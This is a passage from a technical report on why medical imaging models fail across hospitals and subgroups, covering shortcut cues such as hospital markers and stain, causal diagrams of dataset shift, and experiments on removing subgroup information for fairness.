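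A successful invariant model still ignores useful information. On Colored MNIST, it is 75% accurate even in a domain where predicting from colour alone would be 90% accurate. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes using the invariant model's predictions as provisional labels in the new domain to learn how colour relates to the label there. With enough unlabelled images, the invariant model needs to be only slightly better than chance for this to work. The method requires the stable and unstable features to be independent given the label, the condition that the anticausal graph implies for F and C.

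## Why do medical imaging models fail at a new hospital?

Unlike the background that fills most of a bird photograph, the misleading cue in a medical scan may be a metal letter in one corner or the shade of a dye, and the people who build the model may never notice it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained the same type of network on chest X-rays from different hospital systems and tested how well each version recognised signs of pneumonia elsewhere.

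| Hospital system | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University Network for Patient Care | 3,807 | 1.0% |

They trained one network on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both, and kept the Indiana data for testing. They measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

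| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did significantly worse on the other hospital's X-rays than on new X-rays from their own. Neither network's drop at Indiana was statistically significant, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

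The bottom row is strange because the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the mixture but only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital separately, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. It was no better at recognising pneumonia within either hospital, so the gain must come from comparisons between X-rays from different hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia X-rays in the two collections and only 20% of the others. Zech and colleagues calculated that a rule that ignores the patient and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one has an AUC of 0.861 on the mixture.

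A network can follow that rule only if it can tell which hospital an X-ray came from. A separate network did this correctly for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the frame to mark left and right, but cropping them out would not have hidden the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

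Building a model for a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they reviewed the images by hand.

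### Pooling hospitals creates a spurious path

The study contains no causal diagram, but its pooled training set fits this one, in which "marks" are the tokens, contrast settings and other traces of how a hospital makes its images:

```
  hospital ───► pneumonia
     │              │
     ▼              ▼
   marks ────────► image
```

In data from one hospital, the hospital is constant, so the path marks ← hospital → pneumonia is blocked and the marks carry no information about the disease. Pooling data from two hospitals opens the path, because the hospital now varies and affects both the marks and the label. A network trained in the ordinary way then predicts the training labels better by using the marks. A third hospital has its own marks and pneumonia rate, so a selection node would point into both.

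The path needs both of its arrows, because if pneumonia were equally common in the two hospitals, recognising the hospital would be just as easy but would not help predict pneumonia. Zech and colleagues in effect tested this. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each set overall, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. In the diagram, that changes only the strength of the arrow from hospital to pneumonia. The second column below gives the AUC of a rule that uses only the hospital, calculated from the proportions.

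| Pneumonia rate at NIH / Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Network on the same two hospitals | Network on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The results match the diagram well. With equal rates, the network did about as well at Indiana as at the hospitals it had trained on. Making the rates unequal in either direction raised the score at the training hospitals but not at Indiana.

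It is less certain whether the shortcut made the network worse at Indiana or merely failed to help there. The scores fall from 0.732 to 0.641, but with 39 cases the 95% confidence intervals (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730) overlap. In the first experiment, the network trained on all the data from both hospitals had the highest score of the three at Indiana, possibly because it had seen more images and more variety. So pooling can be worthwhile, but it makes the score measured on the pooled hospitals unreliable. That score was 0.931, while the score at a new hospital was 0.815.

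### Three ways in which hospitals can differ

The pooled diagram combines two differences between hospitals, in how common the disease is and in how the images look. A third is in how people assign the labels. Here is each on its own:

```
  Prevalence:    [S] ───► disease ───► image

  Acquisition:   disease ───► image ◄─── marks ◄─── [S]

  Annotation:    disease ───► image ───► label ◄─── [S]
```

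The first two diagrams assume that the label records the disease correctly. Castro and colleagues draw diagrams of medical datasets with square nodes for the domain, and their classification of shifts includes these three. However, the simplified versions above and the responses derived from them are this report's interpretation.

**Prevalence.** No prediction transfers directly when S points at the label, but Bayes' rule gives a correction, because P(image | disease) stays the same:

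new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the new hospital / odds of disease at the old one)

If a correct model for Mount Sinai gives an X-ray a 50% chance of pneumonia, the same X-ray should get a chance of about 2% at NIH, because the odds of pneumonia are 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH. This correction needs only an estimate of the new hospital's disease rate. When the training data come from several hospitals, it is better to close the path through the hospital first, by resampling or weighting the data so that the disease is equally common in each hospital, as with backgrounds in Waterbirds.

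A difference in prevalence alone multiplies all the odds by the same number, which doesn't change their order, so it can't lower the AUC within a hospital. Yet the Mount Sinai network had an AUC of 0.717 on NIH X-rays, while NIH's own network had 0.750 despite training on far fewer pneumonia cases, so something other than prevalence must also have differed.

**Acquisition.** The disease is as common as before and looks the same in the body, but the scanner, the markers or the staining changes. As with the bird photographs, a prediction from the raw image doesn't transfer. Reweighting by disease rate doesn't help with an unfamiliar scanner. The preferred response is to convert all the images to one standard appearance, or to randomise the marks during training so that they carry no information. In pooled data, either method also closes the spurious path by removing the arrow from hospital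 to marks. But both require someone to know which marks to treat, and in the NIH images most regions contained some.

A model can fail at a new hospital because annotation differs, so the same image gets a different label even when the patients and images are comparable. Mount Sinai's labels came from a program that read radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist raised it as a possibility, which was a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. Suppose that out of 100 X-rays, 10 show definite pneumonia, 20 possible pneumonia and 70 none. A loose rule marks 30 as positive and a strict rule marks 10. Correcting for the lower rate would scale down the odds for every X-ray, when only the possible cases should change. Changing the contrast of the images would not help either, but relabeling both collections by one rule would.

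The arrow from image to label in the third diagram is debatable. Castro and colleagues point out that a radiologist's report may also draw on blood tests and other results, in which case the disease influences the label through a path that doesn't include the image.

| What S points into | Favoured response | Data that would reveal the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Balance the hospitals, or correct the odds | Disease rates from the same diagnostic test at both hospitals |
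| Marks | Standardise or randomise the images | The same patients or tissue slides imaged at both hospitals |
| Label | Relabel by one rule | The same images labelled by both hospitals |

Ordinary collections of images and labels contain none of the data in the last column, so Zech and colleagues could not say how much of Mount Sinai's 34.2% pneumonia rate was due to its labelling and how much to its patients, most of whom were too ill to travel to the radiology department. They thought both contributed. Pneumonia may also look different in sicker patients, and none of the three diagrams includes this possibility.

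*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) tested models on mammograms from three sources and found all five of Castro and colleagues' types of shift at once. The masses were malignant in 36 of 78 test cases at Duke University, 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a dataset from the company iCAD. All the models did worse away from the site where they were trained, and with so many differences between the sources, the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. A network trained on the pooled data could also use the source as a shortcut, since calling every iCAD mass malignant would be right 99.6% of the time.

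### COVID-19: one source for each label

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system from the same kind of data. The positive images were 408 X-rays from an online repository, collected from figures in scientific papers and from websites. For negatives, they used the same 112,120 NIH X-rays as Zech and colleagues, all taken by 2015, before the disease existed.

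The source therefore predicts the label perfectly. This link comes from how people assembled the dataset, so it belongs to a sampling node, like the photographer's signature that appears only on waterbird pictures. DeGrave and colleagues call this worst-case confounding. In a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), co-author Joseph Janizek said it lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

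Most of the responses derived above can't be used here. Balancing would need COVID-19 X-rays from the NIH collection or healthy ones from the online repository, and there are none. Similarly, a version of Waterbirds where every background matches the bird has no minority groups. Invariance penalties also fail, because a representation with no information about the source would have no information about the label. DeGrave and colleagues rule out unsupervised domain adaptation for this reason.

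They trained networks on this dataset and tested them on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain, where the networks lost about half their predictive performance. Networks trained on the Valencian data also did well on new images from the same sources and badly on the other dataset. The Valencian data look much safer, because the positive and negative images came from one region and the same research team published both, but the negatives were from a single hospital and the positives from several, in a different period.

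DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, so network size wasn't the cause. Differences in labelling were a more plausible explanation. X-rays chosen for scientific papers probably show visible disease, whereas the Valencian labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. So the team relabelled the Valencian images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Performance still dropped, which makes differences in the images the more likely cause.

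The researchers edited the images to find out what the networks were using. They swapped the left and right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of almost 300 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, which nearly always had a smaller effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds. Only a few images were edited in these ways, so the factors illustrate how strong the shortcut can be and are not averages.

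The networks had also learned something about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second type of network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones. This network made the lungs more opaque, as COVID-19 does, but it also changed the markers and the edges of the image.

A test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, so if either were associated with COVID-19 in both, a network could use it and pass the test. Zech and colleagues give a clearer example, the collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube that shows up on the X-ray. Inferring a collapsed lung from the tube might work at every hospital, and in a diagram with no selection node on the tube, this shortcut passes the transfer test. It fails for the patients who most need a diagnosis,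 who have just arrived in the emergency department and don't have a tube yet. The selection node S should then point into the tube, because the change that matters is from treated to untreated patients.

### Tissue slides from five hospitals

Camelyon17-WILDS, a dataset in the WILDS benchmark, was built to study differences in acquisition. It contains about 450,000 patches cut from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands. The task is to say whether the centre of a patch contains any breast cancer that has spread to the lymph node. Researchers train models on data from three hospitals, use a fourth to choose settings and test on the fifth. The fifth is the test hospital because its slides looked the most different.

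| Patches from | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|
| The three training hospitals | 93.2% |
| The fourth hospital | 84.9% |
| The fifth hospital | 70.3% |

The first figure is somewhat inflated, since those patches came from the same 30 slides as the training patches. The last, accuracy at the fifth hospital, is very unstable, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten runs that differed only in their random starting point. Adding one of that hospital's ten slides to the training data raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%, so harder slides alone don't explain the low accuracy there.

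Half the patches from every hospital contain tumour, so there is no arrow from hospital to label like the one that caused the pneumonia shortcut. Performance still drops sharply at a new hospital, which suggests that the acquisition diagram applies. The likely cause is the stain, a pair of dyes that laboratories apply in slightly different ways.

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) report in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* that stain colour is nevertheless correlated with the label in the training set. This may be because the balancing equalised the classes within each hospital but not within each slide, and a slide with a large tumour contributes mostly tumour patches. With only 30 training slides, a model could therefore use a slide's tint as a cue to the label.

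Gao and colleagues also describe a difference between the hospitals that a model shouldn't ignore. Most patients at two of the training hospitals had an earlier stage of cancer, while nearly half of those at the third had a later one. Stage depends on the size and number of tumours in the lymph nodes, and it is correlated with other visible features of the tissue. The diagram, again an interpretation, needs two selection nodes:

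```
  [S] ───► stage ───► tumour ───► image ◄─── stain ◄─── [S]
```

Both the stain and the features related to stage vary with the hospital, but only the stain is irrelevant to the task. A penalty that removed everything related to the hospital would also remove useful signs of cancer. According to the diagram, it is better to randomise only the stain. When Gao and colleagues did this, accuracy at the fifth hospital reached 90.5%, compared with the previous best of 75.3%.

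Hospital marks are still present in much larger models. Pathology foundation models are networks pretrained on huge numbers of slides, whose features other researchers then reuse for their own tasks. Ten of them went through a test by de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, on 2,000 patches of five cancer types from five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar features and calculated a robustness index over the whole set:

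robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

Virchow2 was the only model with an index above 1, at 1.2. The lowest score the paper discusses is 0.74, for Phikon-v2, whose features predicted the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%.

Features that reveal the hospital do no harm if the final classifier doesn't use them, so de Jong and colleagues also examined the mistakes of a nearest-neighbour classifier. When it chose the wrong cancer type, they checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. By chance, one in five would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. The share was higher for all ten models, and for Phikon-v2 the closest misleading neighbour came from the same centre more than 95% of the time.

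Standardising the images has not been enough to fix this. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues tested 20 such models, normalising stain colour and also correcting the features for each centre, and performance still dropped between centres. Centres also differ in their scanners, surgical techniques and laboratory protocols, according to the 34-centre benchmark used in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026).

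### Combining rebalancing with disentanglement

A spurious path can be closed at either end, by rebalancing the data or by keeping the cue out of the features. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares the two approaches and their combination. Its causal graph has a confounder that influences both the disease label and the cue, but no selection nodes.

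In one task, the network looked for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and the cue was the patient's sex. The researchers selected the training images so that 95% showed either men with fluid or women without it. In another, the network looked for drusen, small deposits under the retina, and the cue was an artificial filter that imitated a difference between scanners. The main test reversed the link, so 95% of its images had the combinations that were rare in training. A model that relies on the cue should then do worse than guessing.

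Disentanglement splits the network's features into two parts, one that has to predict the disease and one that has to predict the cue. A penalty discourages statistical dependence between them. Müller and Berens tried three such penalties. They also tried an adversary, which works on a single set of features. Rebalancing meant drawing the rare combinations more often. The table gives the AUC on the reversed test sets.

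| Penalty | Chest X-rays | Chest X-rays, rebalanced | Retinal scans | Retinal scans, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Adversary | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MMD | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Müller and Berens conclude that the best models combine the two approaches, and they recommend distance correlation with rebalancing. The results on the retinal scans support this. On the chest X-rays, however, the combination beat rebalancing alone by 0.01, while scores varied by 0.04 or 0.05 between repetitions. Rebalancing produced nearly all of the improvement there, and adding the adversary or MMD to it made the results worse.

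Combining rebalancing with the distance correlation penalty had a clearer advantage in reducing how much information about the cue stayed in the features. After rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could still recover the patient's sex from the disease features 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. Adding the penalty reduced this to 54%. For the retinal filter, recovery fell from 80% to 55%. Rebalancing mostly trains a network not to use the cue, while the penalty removes most of it from the features. This could matter if someone later trained a new classifier on the same features with unbalanced data.

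MMD probably did badly because of how the study used it. Its formula compares the distributions of the disease features and the cue features, and two sets of features can have the same distribution without being independent. If the two sets were exact copies of each other, the penalty would be about zero. With rebalancing and MMD, the disease features for the retinal scans revealed the filter 96% of the time, more often than with no intervention. The mutual information penalty does measure dependence and worked well even without rebalancing, but training on the chest X-rays took 52 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

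How much the methods help depends on how strong the link is in the training data. Müller and Berens varied its strength up to 98%, and for the retinal scans the methods began to help noticeably only at around 90%. They justify testing such strong links by citing the COVID-19 datasets that DeGrave and colleagues examined. But the link in those datasets was perfect, which rules out rebalancing.

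## Does hiding a patient's subgroup from the model help?

A chest X-ray can reveal the patient's race as well as the hospital where it was taken. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally believed was impossible. The networks' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, and 0.81 on mammograms.

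Gichoya and colleagues found no simple explanation for how networks recognise race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, diagnoses and body build together reached only 0.65. One ninth of an X-ray was usually enough for almost full accuracy. Networks still recognised race after filtering so heavy that the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. The researchers therefore doubt that anyone can make a model "colorblind" by removing information about race.

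Race is easier to predict from some kinds of image than from others. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) used networks to predict demographics from echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex well, including at other institutions, but they predicted race less accurately, and their race predictions did not generalise well. They seemed to infer race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the patient population.

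Subgroup separability is the accuracy with which a network can predict a patient's subgroup from the image. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, list it for eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, measured by AUC:

| Dataset | Sex | Age (under 60 or not) | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA (retinal photographs) | 0.64 | 0.81 | – |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 0.72 | 0.80 | – |
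| Fitzpatrick17k (skin) | – | – | 0.89 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| MIMIC (chest X-rays) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

A network that could recognise a patient's subgroup does not necessarily use it for diagnosis. Fair representation learning methods try to prevent a model from using the subgroup by training it so that its internal representation contains no information about the subgroup. They usually rely on penalties like those described earlier, such as an adversary.

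### Subgroups that nobody recorded

Such a penalty needs a record of each patient's subgroup, but some important subgroups aren't recorded, such as the patients with a chest tube in the earlier collapsed lung example. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined the errors of a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the network missed had no tube, and then recorded which test images showed a tube. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a tube and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 hid this difference because 80% of the collapsed lungs had a tube.

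A model can perform poorly on a subgroup without using a shortcut. The same team studied a network that detected 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the cases. There is no cue to hide here, so more images of subtle fractures would probably help more than a penalty.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also searched for unrecorded subgroups automatically, by clustering the network's features for images of the same class. Among images of collapsed lungs, 17% showed a tube in the cluster with more errors, compared with 84% in the cluster with fewer. The method did not separate the known subgroups in a collection of bone X-rays, so failing to find subgroups this way is weak evidence that none exist.

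### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

Once the subgroup is recorded, the next step is to ask why it helps predict the label. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones and colleagues give three possible reasons, each with its own causal graph. In the simplified versions below, A is the subgroup, Z the disease, Y the recorded label, F the image features that the disease causes, and C the features that reveal the subgroup.

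```
  Prevalence:     C ◄─── A ───► Z ───► F
                                │
                                └────► Y

  Presentation:   C ◄─── A ───► F ◄─── Z ───► Y

  Annotation:     C ◄─── A ───► Y ◄─── Z ───► F
```

In a prevalence disparity, the disease is more common in one subgroup. For example, if racial groups have unequal access to dermatology clinics, the proportion of lesions seen there that are cancerous may differ between the groups. In a presentation disparity, the same disease looks different across subgroups. Hospitals in one region might refer patients for ultrasound later than hospitals elsewhere, so their scans show more advanced disease. In an annotation disparity, people or programs label data from different subgroups by different standards. A language model that extracts labels from radiology reports might make more mistakes in Spanish than in English.

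Without the extra arrow from A, the subgroup features C would add no information about the label Y once the disease features F are known. In each graph, the arrow creates an open path from C to Y. In the prevalence graph, the path runs through A and Z, and it is open because nobody observes the disease directly. In the presentation graph, F is a collider, so using F opens the path. In the annotation graph, A affects the label directly. An ordinarily trained network will therefore tend to use C in all three cases.

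Images and labels alone may not be enough to determine which graph is right. Suppose 10 of every 100 women's X-rays show a faint shadow and are labelled negative, while men's X-rays with the same shadow are labelled positive. The labellers may have missed disease in those women, or the shadow may be harmless in women. The first explanation would require new labels, and the second a model that treats men and women differently.

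Even with the right graph, someone has to decide whether the model should use the path. Age is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so a model that reads brain scans should use it. Suppose that 2% of younger patients and 20% of older ones have the disease, and that a certain sign is twice as likely in patients who have it, whatever their age. A patient with the sign then has a 4% chance of having the disease if younger and a 33% chance if older. If the two age groups are equally large, a model without access to age gives both patients a 20% chance.

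Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the path would still exist in an unbiased setting where doctors would use the model. The link between age and Alzheimer's disease would still exist there, but the errors in Spanish-language labels should not. They call this guide simplistic because deciding what counts as unbiased can require medical and ethical judgement.

### Why removal cannot help without a shift

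Most benchmarks split one dataset at random into training and test data, so any disparity in one is also in the other. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that removing subgroup information is futile in this situation. They define two properties that a fair representation should have:

- **Effective:** in the training data, ordinary training would have encoded information about the subgroup, and the fair representation contains none.
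- **Harmless:** in the test data, the fair representation keeps everything in the image that helps to predict the label.

The proof assumes that ordinary training keeps the features that help to predict the label and ignores the rest. It then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that removal is effective. Ordinary training must then have encoded C, which it does only if C helps to predict the label beyond what F provides. The training data are therefore biased.
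2. Suppose that removal is harmless. A representation without subgroup information cannot use C, so it depends on F alone. It loses nothing only if C adds nothing to F in the test data, so the test data are unbiased.
3. If the two datasets have the same distribution, they cannot be biased and unbiased at once. Removal therefore cannot be both effective and harmless.

In terms of mutual information I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, the second step uses

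I(Y; F, C) = I(Y; F) + I(Y; C | F)

A representation that depends only on F can contain at most the first term, so the second must be zero if nothing is lost.

The first step isn't fully justified, because F can also reveal the subgroup. If a disease is more common in men, signs of the disease make it more likely that the patient is a man. The conclusion still holds, because a representation that keeps everything relevant is enough to compute the best possible prediction of the label. If the representation is independent of the subgroup, so is that prediction. In that case, an ordinary model that kept only the information needed for this prediction would have no subgroup information to remove.

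In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect two conditions in the CheXpert X-rays after removing half of the positive cases among women from both the training and the test data. After ordinary training, a separate classifier could recover the patient's sex from the features with an AUC of 0.98, far more than the modest difference in disease rates would require. The table shows the results of applying the strongest versions of two penalties, one requiring independence from sex and the other requiring independence from sex given the label. The Dutch benchmark uses tabular records instead of images.

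| | Ordinary training | Independent | Independent given the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for fluid in the lungs | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AUC for an enlarged heart | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| AUC on the Dutch benchmark | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| AUC for recovering sex (fluid task) | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Gap in error rates between the sexes (fluid task) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Gap in calibration between the sexes (fluid task) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

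The penalties slightly reduced the AUC on the X-rays, as the proof would lead us to expect, and neither removed all the information about sex. They made the error rates more equal, but they made the predicted risks less accurate for at least one sex relative to the other. The marginal penalty was much more costly on the Dutch data. With different disease rates π₀ and π₁ in two groups, a classifier that gives positive answers equally often in both must satisfy

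error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

This is the general form of the earlier example in which a classifier had to mislabel at least 80 of 200 birds.

Parikh and colleagues conclude that a model should encode only the subgroup information it needs to predict accurately and fairly, and that it may need some. They suggest that earlier studies found benefits because their methods removed only part of this information, which can usefully regularize a network. The futility proof does not rule this out, since its assumption about ordinary training can fail when data are scarce.

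Partly removing demographic information can also make errors more equal in large pretrained models. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used a formula to remove the sex, race and age information that a linear classifier could read from the models' features. Age groups then differed less in how often the system called sick patients healthy. More flexible classifiers could still recover some of the demographic information.

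### 660 training runs with a shift

Removal has a better chance of helping when the training data are biased and the test data are not. Jones and colleagues tested this on the five datasets and eleven combinations in the table of separability. They treated the original datasets as unbiased and created three biased versions of each by altering half of the positive cases in one subgroup:

- For a prevalence disparity, they dropped these cases from the dataset.
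- For a presentation disparity, they made the images less sharp.
- For an annotation disparity, they changed the labels to negative.

They compared ordinary training with two removal methods, one adversarial and one that requires independence given the label. With four versions of the data and five repetitions, this came to 11 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 660 training runs.

When both training and test data were unaltered, the adversarial method matched ordinary training or did worse for every combination and both subgroups. When only the training data were biased, it clearly helped in just one case, presentation disparities with high separability, where it raised accuracy for the subgroup with the altered images. It helped little with the other two disparities. With low separability, it reduced accuracy for both subgroups, sometimes by a lot. The second method showed the same pattern.

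The effect of separability may arise because a network can remove an obvious subgroup signal without losing much other information. If the signal is faint, the features that reveal the subgroup may be hard to separate from those that reveal the disease.

Separability also affects how much harm a bias does in the first place. The probability that a model learns for an image x is

P(y | x) = Σ_a P(y | x, a) P(a | x)

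If the image reveals the patient's subgroup, the network can learn a separate rule for each subgroup, including a wrong rule for the one with bad labels. If it doesn't, the network applies the same rule to everyone, and correct labels from one subgroup help the other. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, tested this by changing 25% of the positive labels in one subgroup to negative. They found no significant loss of accuracy where separability (how well the subgroup can be predicted from the image) was below 0.9. Above 0.9, the mislabelled subgroup lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other was mostly unaffected.

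However, these experiments cannot isolate the effect of separability, because all six combinations above 0.9 are chest X-rays and all five below it are skin or retinal images from much smaller collections. The type of image or the amount of data could explain part of the pattern.

*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) found similar effects using only mammograms, mislabelling one subgroup at a time. When the subgroups could not be told apart, the damage depended on the validation labels used to set the threshold for a positive answer. With correct validation labels, the network still detected about 91% of positive cases in every subgroup. With biased validation labels, it detected about 83% in every subgroup, including those whose own labels were correct. When the mislabelled subgroup was small and easy to recognise, its detection rate fell even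 with correct validation labels.

### Why the graphs and the experiment disagree

A year before these results, *No Fair Lunch* gave nearly the opposite advice. Jones and colleagues thought that removing subgroup information might be suitable for unfair prevalence disparities. They doubted that presentation disparities had any general remedy other than collecting better data.

The graphs support the earlier advice. If a disparity exists in the training data but not where doctors will use the model, a selection node S points into the same variable as the extra arrow from A. The original graphs do not include S, so adding it is an interpretation. For a prevalence disparity, S points into Z, and the way the disease produces F stays the same. A model that uses only F then needs at most a correction for the overall disease rate. For a presentation disparity, S points into F, so the meaning of the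 disease features changes, and hiding C cannot correct for that change. For an annotation disparity, S points into the label, so no choice of inputs makes the prediction stable.

We can also read off which independence condition the disease features satisfy, as in the earlier comparison of penalties. If the labels in the prevalence and presentation graphs are accurate, the graphs and the experiment compare as follows:

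| Disparity | Is F independent of the subgroup? | Did removal help? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Only given the label | Little or not at all |
| Presentation | No, with or without the label | Yes, with high separability |
| Annotation | Only without conditioning on the label | Little or not at all |

Removal thus helped only where neither penalty matches the graph.

Part of the explanation may be the size of each bias, which a graph does not show. Suppose that the two subgroups are equally large and equally likely to have the disease, and that the network recognises them perfectly. A patient in the altered subgroup has an image that implies an 80% chance of disease. With unlimited data, the models would give these probabilities:

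| Alteration to half of the positive cases | Ordinary training | Disease features only |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped from the dataset | 67% | 75% |
| Labelled negative | 40% | 60% |

Dropping cases halves the odds, which is a weak shortcut compared with the 19 to 1 odds of the Waterbirds backgrounds. Both models still give the right answer if the threshold is one half, so hiding the subgroup gains little, as the experiment found. With false labels, hiding the subgroup should turn a wrong answer into a right one, but the experiment found little benefit there too. The adversary may have damaged the disease features while removing the subgroup features, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

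Removing subgroup information may have worked so well for the presentation disparity because the researchers created it by blurring only the images of positive patients in one subgroup. The blur therefore revealed both the disease and the subgroup. An ordinary network could learn that artificial blur means disease, which is useless on test images without the blur. An adversary that penalises subgroup information would discourage the network from using it. The blur was an added mark, like a hospital's metal token, so removing it left the real signs of disease in place.

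Real presentation disparities often differ from the injected blur. When patients in one region are scanned later, their disease looks more advanced, so removing the features that distinguish the regions would also remove signs of disease. An appendix to the 2024 paper has a separate graph for a feature that the subgroup and the disease produce together, and the blur fits that graph better than the presentation graph. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that injected biases are unlikely to capture the full complexity of real ones.

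Removing subgroup information does not always help, even when the changes to images are artificial. *No Fair Lunch* discusses CIFAR-S, a benchmark that turns some photographs of everyday objects grey. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on it. Jones and colleagues suggest that the loss of colour changed the appearance of the objects themselves, which would make it a presentation disparity. So removal had opposite results for two changes that count as the same disparity. To choose a method, we need to know which features changed and whether a network can separate them from the signs of disease, and the three graphs do not show this.

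### Does fairness carry over to another hospital?

In practice, models face several unknown shifts at once. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on MIMIC chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five collections from elsewhere. The models covered four tasks, four ways of dividing patients by sex, race and age, and six training methods, with different settings and repetitions. For three of the tasks, they measured unfairness as the difference between two subgroups in how often the model missed a disease. For the fourth, recognising X-rays without any finding, they used the difference in how often the model called sick patients healthy.

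After ordinary training, the gap for an enlarged heart between patients under 40 and those over 80 was about 20 percentage points. On new MIMIC images, methods such as group DRO and the adversarial method DANN could nearly close these gaps with little loss of AUC. The fairer models tended to be less consistently calibrated across subgroups, as Parikh and colleagues also found later.

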